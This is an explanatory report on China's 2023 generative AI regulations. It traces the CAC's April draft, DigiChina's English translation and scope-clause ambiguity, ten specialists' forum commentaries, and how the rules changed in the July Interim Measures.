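# DigiChina on China's Generative AI Measures, April to July 2023

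## The April 2023 draft and DigiChina's translation of it

On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The draft, titled Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment), had 21 articles and was open for comment until May 10. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published an English translation by the next day. Later that month it published a forum of short commentaries by ten specialists on what the draft would mean. In July the CAC and six other agencies issued a much-revised final text, the Interim Measures, which took effect on August 15, 2023.

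### DigiChina, the CAC and the rules already in force

DigiChina has translated Chinese laws, regulations and policy papers, and published commentary on them, since 2017. Its early work appeared at New America, a Washington think tank, which said in October 2021 that all new work since March of that year was at Stanford. The Ford Foundation provides most of the funding. Graham Webster edited the project in 2023, and the introduction to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* says the project aims for debate based on facts and primary sources. The exact English wording therefore matters a good deal for readers who don't know Chinese.

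The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, according to *Cyberspace Administration of China*, a profile by Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media. It is the executive arm of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, has also served as a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. In August 2014 it took charge of all online content, though the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that it struggled at first to rein in better-resourced agencies. By 2021 it could act abruptly against very large companies. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) opens with the CAC's action against the ride-hailing company DiDi. Two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC began a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users.

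The April draft relied heavily on two sets of rules already in force. One set, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on March 1, 2022, and Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated it in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. These rules govern the software that ranks feeds, filters searches and assigns jobs to platform workers, and their definition also includes "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms. Article 24 created the algorithm filing requirement. The operator of a service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report on the algorithm. If the papers are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the operator must then display on its site or app.

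Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, counted the registry among the earliest experiments in tools for regulating AI. Formally, it is a registration system, since filers receive a number once their papers are complete. Scholars have since disagreed about how it works in practice under the Interim Measures. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many firms merely register, and Matt Sheehan, who reports that regulators began to treat the process more like licensing.

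The same 2022 rules also refer to the security assessment, which dates from 2018. The operator assesses itself or hires an outside firm. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, the assessment has to cover, among other things, whether the service verifies users' identities, how it protects personal information, and how it reviews content. The operator then submits the report to the cyberspace office and the police, at city level or above, before the service or a new feature goes online. The 2018 rules apply to forums, blogs, chat rooms, livestreams, mini-programs and anything else that lets the public express opinions.

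The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 10, 2023, cover text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces an English version by China Law Translate, a separate translation project, as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The definition of the technology includes "question-and-answer dialogues", so the rules applied to chatbots from the start. Providers must verify their users' identities, keep logs, and label synthetic content that could mislead the public. One short paragraph on training data covers managing it, keeping it secure and following privacy law.

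Regulators adopted the deep synthesis rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu launched a rival, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and SenseTime and Alibaba had also shown models by the day the draft came out (Ye, 2023, *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, Reuters). The deep synthesis rules formally covered chatbots but were written before chatbots had a mass audience. Three months after those rules took effect, the CAC released another set in draft.

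### What the draft contained

The draft places most of its duties on the "provider". *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, defines generative AI broadly in Article 2, as technology that generates content "based on algorithms, models, or rules". Article 2 also sets the scope of the Measures, which is discussed separately below because its wording caused problems. Article 3 provides for state support for home-grown innovation and international cooperation in basic AI technology.

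Article 4 requires output to "reflect the Socialist Core Values", the Party's official list of civic ideals. Output may not contain subversion of state power, incitement of separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violent or sexual material, false information, or anything that may upset economic or social order. A later paragraph adds that output "shall be true and accurate", with measures to prevent false information. This is harder for a language model to satisfy than the ban on false content, because a model can produce a confident falsehood without anyone asking for it. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun called accuracy practically impossible to guarantee in its bilingual digest, *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*. Article 4 also requires steps against discrimination at every stage from algorithm design to service, and bars the use of advantages in data or algorithms for unfair competition.

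Under Article 5, a provider bears responsibility "as the producer of the content generated by the product". The article extends this to anyone who offers an API, a programming interface through which one company's software can use another company's model. If a firm rents out its model and a client builds a homework app on it, the firm would be responsible for the app's output, although the client designed the app and chose its users. The deep synthesis rules had treated "technical supporters" as a separate category from service providers, with a partly separate list of duties, but the April draft dropped that category. Where personal information is involved, the provider also has the legal duties of a "personal information handler", DigiChina's term for roughly what European law calls a data controller.

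Article 6 requires a provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC under the 2018 rules and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules before offering a product to the public. This was stricter than the 2022 rules, which allowed ten working days after launch for the filing. The older rules also applied these duties only to services able to shape opinion or mobilise people, and Article 6 has no such limit. *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, interprets this to mean that every generative AI product would count as such a service. A public tool for making phone wallpaper would then go through the same procedure as a chatbot that discusses the news.

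The draft went furthest beyond earlier rules on training data. Article 7 makes providers responsible for the legality of the data they use, both in pre-training (the first, massive round of training) and in "optimization training", DigiChina's literal translation of a term for what engineers normally call fine-tuning. The data must comply with the Cybersecurity Law and contain nothing that infringes intellectual property. If it includes personal information, the provider needs the consent of the people concerned or another legal basis. The provider must also be able to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Developers gather most such data by copying huge numbers of web pages, which Duan and colleagues pointed out inevitably include copyrighted works. Lawyers in China and elsewhere were still arguing over whether training on such works is an infringement, so even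 a careful company could not be sure it complied. Article 8 requires providers that use human annotators, who label examples for a model to learn from, to write clear rules for them, train them, and spot-check their work.

Several articles concern users. Providers must collect users' real identities (Article 9), state the service's intended users and uses, and guard against "excessive reliance on or addiction to generated content" (Article 10). Article 11 forbids them to illegally keep inputs that could reveal who a user is, build profiles from users' inputs, or pass those inputs to others, unless another law provides otherwise. Articles 9 and 11 are in tension, because a provider that knows every user's name can link each stored prompt to a person, and the deep synthesis rules already require it to keep logs. How well Article 11 protects users therefore depends heavily on what "illegally"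 means. Article 12 bans content that discriminates by a user's race, nationality or sex. Article 13 requires providers to have a complaints system and to respond promptly to anyone who asks them to correct, delete or mask personal information.

Article 15 requires providers to do more than filter forbidden output that they discover or users report. They must also prevent a repeat within three months "through such methods as optimization training". The phrase "such methods as" leaves room for fixes other than retraining, though many summaries described a duty to retrain within three months. Commentators interpreted the provision in two compatible ways. Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, saw a grace period that let the CAC avoid shutting down too many products. Duan and colleagues saw a technical obstacle, since engineers often cannot trace a bad answer to its origin in the model.

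Article 16 requires images, videos "and other content" to be labelled in line with the deep synthesis rules. Those rules cover some AI-generated text, since they list "smart dialogue or smart writing" among the services that need a conspicuous label where they might mislead the public. Duan and colleagues also read them as covering text. Zhang therefore went too far in writing that no similar rule bound AI-generated text.

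Article 17 requires providers to disclose the source, scale, type and quality of training data, the annotation rules, and the "foundational algorithms and technological systems". They must do so according to the requirements of the CAC and other departments, but Inside Privacy found it unclear who should receive the information. Sun and Zeng observed in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that disclosure is more plainly difficult for a business that builds on somebody else's open-source model, because the developers of many such models never fully disclosed their training data. The remaining duties are lighter. Providers must keep the service stable (Article 14), guide users towards sensible use (Article 18), and suspend or cut off those who use it for spam, malware or online hype (Article 19). Users may report bad output to the authorities.

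Article 20 applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information where those laws cover the violation. Where they don't, the draft sets its own penalties, starting with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the violation. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, the penalties are suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $14,600 by Zhang's conversion). The recommendation-algorithm rules set the same range of fines. Suspension would hurt a company the size of Baidu much more than a fine this small.

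### How the translation was made

Four people translated the draft, and DigiChina credited them in randomised order: Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Zac Haluza, an associate editor at DigiChina, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University. Webster edited the translation, consulting China Law Translate's version. All four then wrote for DigiChina's forum, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, for which Webster wrote the introduction and Toner the first commentary. DigiChina's newsletter announced the translation on April 12 with the line "Novel rules about training data and accuracy of generated media circulated for comment". That was a fair choice of what to call new, since the deep synthesis rules had only one paragraph on training data.

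Creemers (2022) had already used this method in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, with Webster editing and China Law Translate's text for comparison. When the final deep synthesis rules came out, DigiChina simply referred readers to China Law Translate. DigiChina also corrected its translation of the recommendation-algorithm rules, adding a note that the first version gave the wrong year for their entry into force.

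DigiChina printed the complete Chinese text below its English translation of the April draft, so readers of Chinese can check a phrase against the original. Square brackets mark the translators' additions, such as "[mainland]" before "territory".

Zhang quoted China Law Translate's version in her article, so parts of the two translations can be compared. In Article 4, China Law Translate has "subversion of national sovereignty" and DigiChina has "subversion of state power". DigiChina is closer to the Chinese, 国家政权, which means the governing power of the state. In Article 17, China Law Translate refers to "manual tagging" and DigiChina to human annotation, the term an AI engineer would recognise. DigiChina's version has small flaws. It translates one Chinese name for the CAC, 国家网信部门, as the "state cyberspace and information department" in Article 6 and the "state cybersecurity and informatization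 department" in Article 7, and a newcomer could take these for two offices. The inconsistency may be due to four translators working quickly.

### The scope clause in Article 2

A more serious difficulty is in the clause that determines whom the rules cover, because its meaning depends on how its two halves connect.

| Version | First half | Second half | What joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese original | 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品 | 面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的 | a comma |
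| DigiChina | "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" | "the provision of services to the public" | "and to" |
| Duan and colleagues | "the research, development, and utilization of generative AI products" | "provide services to the public" | "to" |
| Zhong Lun | "the research, development and utilization of generative artificial intelligence products" | "services to the general public" | "when they become" |

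With DigiChina's "and to", the Measures would apply to research, development and use of generative AI and, separately, to public services. They would therefore cover a university laboratory that trained a model and never let anyone outside use it. In the other two versions, the rules apply only to those who develop or use such products in order to serve the public, so they would not cover the laboratory.

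The Chinese text favours the single condition. A rough word-for-word rendering is "develop, use generative AI products, to the public within the PRC's borders provide services", followed by the particle 的 and then "these Measures apply". In legal Chinese, that particle closes a condition, much like "where someone does the following". Article 2 has only one, at the end of the second half, and it covers everything before it. A drafter who meant two separate cases would more likely have closed each with its own 的, or put a word for "and" or "or" between them. Sun and Zeng also argued that service to the public is "a cumulative requirement rather than a separate one". They quoted DigiChina's wording, which they attributed to "a widely circulated translation", and called it misleading.

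Although only the service counts on this reading, the mention of research and development still matters because it extends the rules back to the stage at which a company builds a product it means to offer the public. The duties on training data and annotation in Articles 7 and 8 apply at that stage.

Lawyers writing in English did not all agree on the draft's scope. Inside Privacy tied research and development to AI "offered to" the public. Hogan Lovells, another international law firm, treated research and public services as separate parts of the scope, much as DigiChina did, but noted that the obligations fall mainly on providers. Toner also noticed this mismatch. In her forum commentary, she quoted the first half of the English sentence, called it "ambitious and unusual" to hold researchers to such standards, and wondered why the remaining articles seemed to address only providers of products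 and services. Much of the contradiction comes from the "and" in DigiChina's translation, which she had helped to produce.

Even if DigiChina's reading were right and the draft covered pure research, it would have required almost nothing of a laboratory that offered no service. Article 5 defines providers by the services they offer, the duties from Article 7 onward bind providers or presuppose a service, and only providers face the penalties in Article 20. The broad English wording could still alarm people by suggesting that China intended to regulate AI research itself.

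The single condition depends on the meaning of "the public", which the draft never defines. Zhong Lun thought that internal use and scientific research seemed to fall outside the draft's scope, but could not tell whether a service sold only to businesses counted as public. Sun and Zeng asked about a model licensed to one company for in-house use, and about an open-source model that anyone can download. The July text settled the point about research. Slaughter and May reported that it expressly excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

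## What ten specialists said about the draft in April 2023

DigiChina published its forum while the draft was still open for comment. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dates the forum to April 19, 2023, eight days after the CAC released the draft. DigiChina asked the contributors, who wrote nine commentaries, what the draft meant for China's AI market, whether companies could comply and still offer a compelling service, and what the draft added to existing rules.

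Four of the ten, Toner, Seaton Huang, Haluza and Creemers, had translated the draft. Kimball Chen was a student editor at DigiChina, and Caroline Meinhardt had been one. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, who wrote together, were lawyers at Covington & Burling. Matt Sheehan worked at the Carnegie Endowment and Paul Triolo at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both Washington think tanks. None of the ten worked at a Chinese AI company, although much of the forum was about what such companies would be able to do.

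### Whether companies could comply

Toner worried most about training data. She allowed that Article 7's standards for data quality might lead Chinese developers to build better filters than their foreign competitors had, which could eventually become an advantage. But she thought it more likely that they would run short of data. The amount of available data already limited how large and sophisticated a model could be, and a developer that had to discard everything of doubtful accuracy or unclear copyright status would have less to train on than a competitor that kept it.

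Her argument depends on regulators enforcing Article 7 roughly as written and on the discarded material being useful. A good book with unclear copyright status would be useful, but spam would be much less so.

Other early readers shared the worry. Huang and Curl (2023), in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, expected the cleaning of scraped web data to be "incredibly expensive". (Sihao Huang, then a student in Beijing, is not the forum's Seaton Huang.) Jeremy Daum, who runs China Law Translate, discussed the draft later in April on The China Project's podcast *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. He called the copyright clause circular because it forbids infringing data without settling whether training on a copyrighted work infringes. He also asked what accuracy would mean for an old picture of a unicorn, which shows an animal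 that doesn't exist but may be a faithful copy of a famous artist's work.

Chen objected to the requirement in Article 4 that output be "true and accurate". A language model learns patterns from a huge body of text, some of it wrong, and writes whatever fits those patterns, whether or not it is true. He argued that a company required to guarantee accuracy at such an early stage would spend more than its Western competitors on moderating data and output, and might give up on selling a product. Chen also complained that the draft didn't define truth. An answer can be correct in every sentence and still mislead by leaving something out, as when it lists a drug's benefits but not its side effects. He could not tell whether such an answer would satisfy Article 4.

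The duty to take measures against false information, also in Article 4, is easier to meet, because a provider can comply by taking sensible measures even if some answers are still wrong. Chen's objection applies to the flat requirement of accuracy, which no developer could have met in 2023. Sheehan wrote in the forum that this requirement made sense for language models but not for images. He seems to have meant that it showed which products the CAC had in mind. He did not think it was feasible, and in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) he called it a "potentially insurmountable" hurdle for chatbots.

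Meinhardt read the draft as a privacy measure. European and Canadian authorities were already investigating how OpenAI handled personal data, and she suggested that Beijing wanted to prevent similar violations by Chinese chatbots. China's Personal Information Protection Law had limited the collection of personal data since late 2021. The draft spelled out what those limits meant for generative AI, and Meinhardt thought this called into question the mass web scraping that developers relied on.

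Meinhardt overstated two of the duties. She wrote that providers would have to obtain prior consent for personal information in their training data, but Article 7 in DigiChina's translation also accepts other procedures that the law allows. Luo and Dan's summary includes that alternative, which could matter a good deal for scraped data because some uses of personal information need no consent. Daum gave the example of a street photograph with a stranger in the background, which he said the privacy law permits. Meinhardt also wrote that providers would have to tell users where their training data came from. But Article 17 ties these disclosures to official requirements, so regulators would decide how much to demand, and perhaps who would see it.

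Meinhardt questioned how companies would handle deletion requests under Article 13. A company can easily delete a stored conversation, but she could not see how it could promise to delete people's details from its training data. Even if it removed a web page from the data, a model already trained on that page would keep what it had learned. Article 13 also mentions masking, which may solve this problem, since a provider could block a person's name in the output without changing the model.

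She concluded that the authorities would gain "a powerful lever" for shutting down a service as soon as they found a privacy violation. The draft's own penalties are slower because they usually start with warnings, but they apply only where existing laws don't. The speed of a shutdown over privacy would therefore depend mostly on the Personal Information Protection Law.

Seaton Huang was more concerned with cost. He expected companies to keep output within political limits either by training on "pre-firewalled" information, presumably material that Chinese censors had already filtered, or by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Either method would require more staff or specialised software, and the security assessment would add further work before launch. Some companies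 saw a business opportunity in this, including QiAnXin, a Chinese cybersecurity company that Huang said was exploring security models and consulting services to help providers meet the requirements.

He also expected the ban on unfair competition to stop an AI search engine from favouring its owner's products, and cited the recommendation-algorithm rules as precedent. Those rules are a looser precedent than he implied, because Article 15, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, forbids "monopolistic or improper competition acts" and interference with other companies' services but doesn't mention a company favouring its own products. Sihao Huang and Curl gave almost the same example, a chat app from Alibaba that promotes Alibaba's goods, but said only that the CAC could choose to use the draft's ban that way.

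### Who would be responsible, and for which services

Article 5 made companies responsible for whatever their models produced through an API. Toner said this appeared to solve in a single sentence a problem that had puzzled European Union policymakers for months. She called the solution "appealingly simple" but doubted it would work well in practice. She argued that the original developer should be responsible for some kinds of problems, but that Article 5 would also make it responsible for a client's decisions about how to design an app and what to let users do.

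Toner disclosed at this point that she sat on OpenAI's board of directors. OpenAI offers its models through an API, the line of business she was discussing, but her argument applies to any developer with an API.

Luo and Dan observed that the draft's definition of a provider seems to include both the company that supplies the underlying technology and the company that builds an application on it. If so, the client would be responsible as well, which complicates her objection. Article 5 doesn't specify how the two should divide the liability, so they would probably have to settle it by contract. Huang and Curl thought a clear assignment of liability could spare China some of the confusion then visible in the United States, while making organisations warier of adopting the technology.

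Toner also asked whether the rules would apply to research, a question that arose largely from the English wording of Article 2. Huang and Curl, who had made their own translation, took development work to be exempt as long as nobody deployed the model publicly. They expected a growing gap between Chinese companies' public models and more advanced ones, trained on a wider range of data, that stayed in the laboratory. But a company could not simply release such a laboratory model later, because Article 7 covers the training data for any product a provider offers.

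Luo and Dan raised two questions about scope that mattered more to their clients. Like Zhong Lun, they could not tell whether "the public" included business customers. Their firm's blog, Inside Privacy, added that the draft does not distinguish consumers from business customers, although some of its duties seem to fit consumers better. The duty to guard against addiction, for example, is unlikely to matter to a company buying an invoicing tool for its accountants.

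They were also unsure whether the rules would cover a foreign provider that doesn't specifically target China. The difficulty is the Chinese verb 面向, roughly "to face" or "to be aimed at". Zhong Lun could not tell whether a service had to be meant for people in China or only be open to them. The firm was certain that a foreign service aimed at the public in China would come under the rules, wherever the company and its servers were located.

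### A new set of rules for each technology

Sheehan treated the draft as an example of how China regulates AI. He contrasted "vertical" rules, each written for a particular application, with "horizontal" rules that cover most uses of AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, then still a bill. The bill sorted applications into four levels of risk, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), which Sheehan co-wrote, had explained in February. It banned some uses, such as social scoring, and put strict conditions on others, such as hiring software. Chatbots faced only transparency requirements, and most other uses only voluntary measures.

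In the forum, Sheehan argued that vertical rules are precise but go out of date quickly, and that the draft illustrated both points. It covered almost the same technology as the deep synthesis rules, with a slightly different description and "code" replacing "virtual scenes" in the list of outputs. The CAC wrote new rules anyway because its worries had changed. It had designed the deep synthesis rules around deepfakes (faked video and audio of real people), not around chatbots with tens of millions of users. (Sheehan wrote that the draft came four months after those rules took effect, but it came three months after.) In his July paper he added that labels work less well against the problems of chatbot text, and that the older rules applied only to services provided over the internet.

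He also thought the CAC had written the draft so fast because it could reuse tools from earlier rules. The main one was the algorithm filing, which the deep synthesis rules had already reused and each new regulation could require again. Sheehan said the filing made developers disclose details of how they trained their algorithms. His earlier work with Du supports this. They had found a screenshot in the registry's user manual showing that developers were asked for the name and source of every dataset behind an algorithm.

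Collecting this information did not guarantee that CAC officials would understand it. Sheehan and Du also cited a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simple language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The filings could also be tedious. Sheehan reported in July that some companies had made more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it.

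Sheehan said other governments could learn from China that separate rules need constant updating, but that reusable tools make each update quicker. On The China Project's podcast, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a consultancy in Beijing, gave a different reason for the speed. She said Chinese regulators can issue an unfinished rule and revise it later without having to argue it through with an opposition, and compared them to startups that "fail fast and often". Other governments could copy the registry, but not the political system that lets regulators work this way. It is also unclear whether a broad law would have spared the CAC the rewriting. European policymakers were struggling with generative AI too, as Toner's comment about APIs shows, and Sheehan had warned in a February article that a horizontal law would also need amending as the technology changed.

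Creemers found the draft unsurprising. Since 2014, he wrote, the CAC had issued very similar rules for every kind of online publishing, with the same sort of list of forbidden content, liability for the large service providers and added security requirements. Seaton Huang agreed that the censorship provisions were no departure. They were right about the rules on output, though many foreign readers treated "Socialist Core Values" as the news. But the older content rules offer little precedent for Article 7, and Triolo doubted that officials who had spent their careers on content control had the technical knowledge to evaluate AI models.

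### What kind of AI the rules would produce

Creemers expected Chinese generative AI to develop differently from ChatGPT. Western discussion was about essays, poems, jokes and political questions. Chinese services would face political censorship, but they would also develop under an industrial policy of building AI into existing products. Baidu had already announced Ernie Bot partnerships with makers of cars and household goods. An assistant in a car has a limited set of tasks, and "People usually don't ask their car or toaster for relationship advice or political opinions", as he put it. He also expected the government to support uses favoured in its five-year plan, such as healthcare and teaching in rural areas short of doctors and teachers.

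Schaefer based a similar forecast on the data rules. A carmaker that trains a system on its own anonymised customer records knows where every record came from, and regulators can check a narrow use more easily than a general chatbot. Kaiser Kuo, the podcast's host, objected that building an enormous neural network for such small tasks was like shooting a fly with a shotgun. Daum also doubted the forecast, because he thought people would keep wanting general AI-generated content and the authorities would act mostly when it caused a disturbance.

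Creemers's reasoning also doesn't account for training data. A narrow product is less likely to give a forbidden answer, but if it runs on a general model such as Ernie, the developer still had to train that model on a vast amount of text. Article 7 would therefore apply to the car's voice assistant as much as to the chatbot. Schaefer's carmaker could avoid this only by training solely on its own data, which is feasible for a system that predicts breakdowns but hardly for one that holds a conversation.

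Haluza saw an opportunity for generative AI in business software. Chinese companies had been slow to buy software as a service, or programs rented online, because moving office routines to the cloud is harder than moving servers there. He thought generative AI might change this by producing advertising images, summarising large amounts of data or running assistants trained on a company's internal documents. Developers might choose such uses as regulatory "safe zones". How safe these were would depend on whether business customers counted as the public, a question Luo and Dan had raised that remained unanswered.

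Haluza also wrote that the draft would require developers to document the whole lifecycle of their products, and that this would help the government feel at ease. The draft has no such requirement. It mentions the lifecycle only in Article 14, which is about keeping the service stable.

Triolo, who was in Beijing in 1996 when China began blocking some foreign news sites, described the years since as a game of cat and mouse between censors and technology. The older methods block websites and look for forbidden terms in searches and emails, but a language model writes a new answer to each question and can discuss a banned subject without using any banned word. Triolo therefore expected the CAC to make companies responsible for what he called political alignment, which means getting the model to avoid unacceptable answers. Companies would do this by choosing their training data, using human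 feedback and building in guardrails around sensitive topics.

He went too far in writing that the system would have no ability to monitor and block output. A provider can filter a prompt or a finished answer before the user sees anything, and keyword blocking still worked, though it was crude and easy to evade. The deep synthesis rules, in the version on AGORA, already required providers to review both prompts and answers and to keep a library of features for recognising illegal content. Article 15 of the draft also mentions content filtering. Baidu's Ernie Bot was refusing questions about Xi Jinping that spring, according to Huang and Curl.

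Triolo's concern about quality holds up better. By his count, more than 20 Chinese companies and organisations were working on such models, and all would have to satisfy the censors without making answers slow or irrelevant. He thought that if the guardrails became too heavy, answers would be predictable and users would lose interest. Huang and Curl hoped Article 15 would counter this by encouraging companies to train models to give acceptable answers instead of refusing whole subjects. But the article also accepts filtering, so a company in a hurry could still have its model refuse those subjects.

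### Predictions that can be tested

Some of these forecasts were conditional. Chen wrote about what would follow if the accuracy requirement passed unrevised, and Huang wrote about the draft as it stood. Sheehan noted that the July text was "significantly less restrictive", so a forecast of hardship that did not come true may still have been a reasonable judgment of the stricter April draft.

- **Data (Toner):** Chinese developers would struggle to assemble enough training data to keep up with foreign competitors. Less probably, strict rules would lead them to better filtering.
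- **APIs (Toner):** Holding API companies responsible for all output would run into practical difficulties.
- **Accuracy (Chen):** An unrevised accuracy requirement would raise costs and discourage companies from selling products.
- **Privacy (Meinhardt):** The authorities would be able to shut down services quickly over privacy violations.
- **Cost (Seaton Huang):** Companies would need extra staff or specialised software for internal censorship.
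- **Method of regulation (Sheehan):** The CAC would have to keep writing rules for new applications, and would do it faster by reusing tools such as the algorithm filing.
- **Products (Creemers and Haluza):** Chinese generative AI would grow mainly through task-specific products and business software. Mass use of general-purpose chatbots would count against this.
- **Censorship (Triolo):** Companies would rely on training data, human feedback and guardrails for political alignment, and the rules would at first serve mainly as a deterrent.

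## How the draft changed by July 2023, and why

Comments on the April draft closed on May 10, 2023. Thirteen days later, on May 23, a meeting of Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) officials approved the Measures, according to Order No. 15, which issued them. The order also records the consent of six other agencies, but doesn't date it. The heads of all seven agencies signed on July 10. An English copy of the official web page, the CAC's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), is time-stamped 3 p.m. on July 13. Several English accounts mistake the July 10 signing date for the publication date. The rules took effect on August 15.

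DigiChina does not appear to have translated the final text. Its newsletter archive lists nothing between April 12 and August 23, 2023, when the project published a forum on a proposed AI law. The Australian National University's archive credits the translation of the draft to DigiChina and the translation of the final text to China Law Translate (2023). AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces the China Law Translate version, which this report uses for English quotations from the final text.

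Some differences between the two English texts are only differences in translation. Training data must have "veracity" in DigiChina's translation of the draft and "truth" in China Law Translate's version of the final text, but the Chinese word is the same. A marked-up comparison in Chinese by the law firm Han Kun avoids this problem and shows some errors in the English. In Article 4, China Law Translate lists the forbidden content but omits the words "must not generate". Its Article 4 also still bans discrimination by race, although the Chinese text dropped "race" and kept "ethnicity". In Article 6, "algorithm resources" should read "computing power".

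### The two texts compared

The final text has 24 articles in five chapters.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | No express exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt without a service to the public (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | "True and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy (Art. 4) |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it (Art. 7) | "Effective measures" to increase it (Art. 7) |
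| Sources of training data | Provider responsible for legality (Art. 7) | Data and underlying models must have lawful sources (Art. 7) |
| Companies offering an API | Responsible as content producers (Art. 5) | Still providers, still responsible (Arts. 9, 22) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services able to shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
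| Users' real names | Required (Art. 9) | Clause dropped |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden (Art. 11) | Clause dropped |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop, remove, correct and report it, with no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
| Details of training | Disclosure as officials require (Art. 17) | Explanation to inspectors (Art. 19) |
| Fines under the Measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |
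| Services from abroad | No specific power | The CAC can have them blocked (Art. 20) |
| Support for industry | One short article (Art. 3) | Three articles (Arts. 3, 5, 6) |

### Who the rules cover

The new Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This settled Toner's question about research. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, counts the exclusion of whole classes of generative AI among the changes that overturned core principles of the draft. For research, that probably overstates the change, because the Chinese draft already seemed to apply only to services offered to the public. The new article mainly made this certain for university laboratories. The retreat would look much bigger to anyone who had read the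 draft in DigiChina's translation, which has "and to". The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* also treats "to the public" as an addition, although those words were in the draft.

The exemption mattered more for ordinary companies. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) wrote that it relieved the worries of many businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently. The text still doesn't define "the public", so it doesn't directly answer Luo and Dan's question about business customers. However, Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, point to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported both using the technology internally and supplying it to other organisations. That opinion made the business software that Haluza had called a possible "safe zone" look considerably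 safer, although it isn't a rule.

Luo and Dan had also asked about foreign services that don't target China. The draft used the verb 面向, "to be aimed at", but the final text has only 向, "to". This weakens the argument that the rules apply only to services meant for Chinese users. Sun and Zeng conclude that the rules cover any service the public in China can reach. They connect the change with people getting around foreign providers' restrictions. For example, ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered logins soon after its release.

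Article 20 lets the CAC ask other bodies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. If a Chinese company builds a foreign model into its own public product, regulators could punish that company directly under Article 21, according to Duan and colleagues.

### Accuracy and forbidden content

Chen's objection to guaranteed accuracy succeeded almost completely. Under Article 4, providers are now to take effective measures, suited to "the characteristics of the service type", to increase the "accuracy and reliability" of output. The reference to service type also deals with Sheehan's point that demanding truth made little sense for images.

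The CAC did not relax its political controls in the same way. Article 4 still bans a list of content, and the final version adds anything that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. It drops content that "may upset economic order or social order" and narrows "false information" to "fake and harmful information", so harmless fiction is safer than before. The final rules require "effective measures" on accuracy, data quality, discrimination and a few other matters, but the ban on subversive or separatist output has no such qualification. For political content, the text therefore doesn't support Brussee's claim that the rules require only "sufficient measures" to prevent the spread of undesired content, and Triolo's concern about heavy guardrails remained. Article 4 now covers using generative AI as well as providing it, which Sun and Zeng take to mean that users must obey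 the ban too.

The July version removed the deadline for preventing a repeat of forbidden output, but providers must still work to prevent it. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, remove it, make corrections by means "such as model optimization training", and report it to the authorities. The duty to report is new. Article 14 keeps the draft's duty to stop generating illegal content on discovering it, although Duan and colleagues say the revision deleted that duty.

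### Training data and responsibility for output

Toner had feared that strict standards would leave Chinese developers short of data. The revision removed part of the problem, because providers no longer have to guarantee that a huge collection of web pages is true, accurate, objective and diverse. In Article 6 the state also promises to promote shared platforms for training data and to open up more public data, but it sets no budget or deadline.

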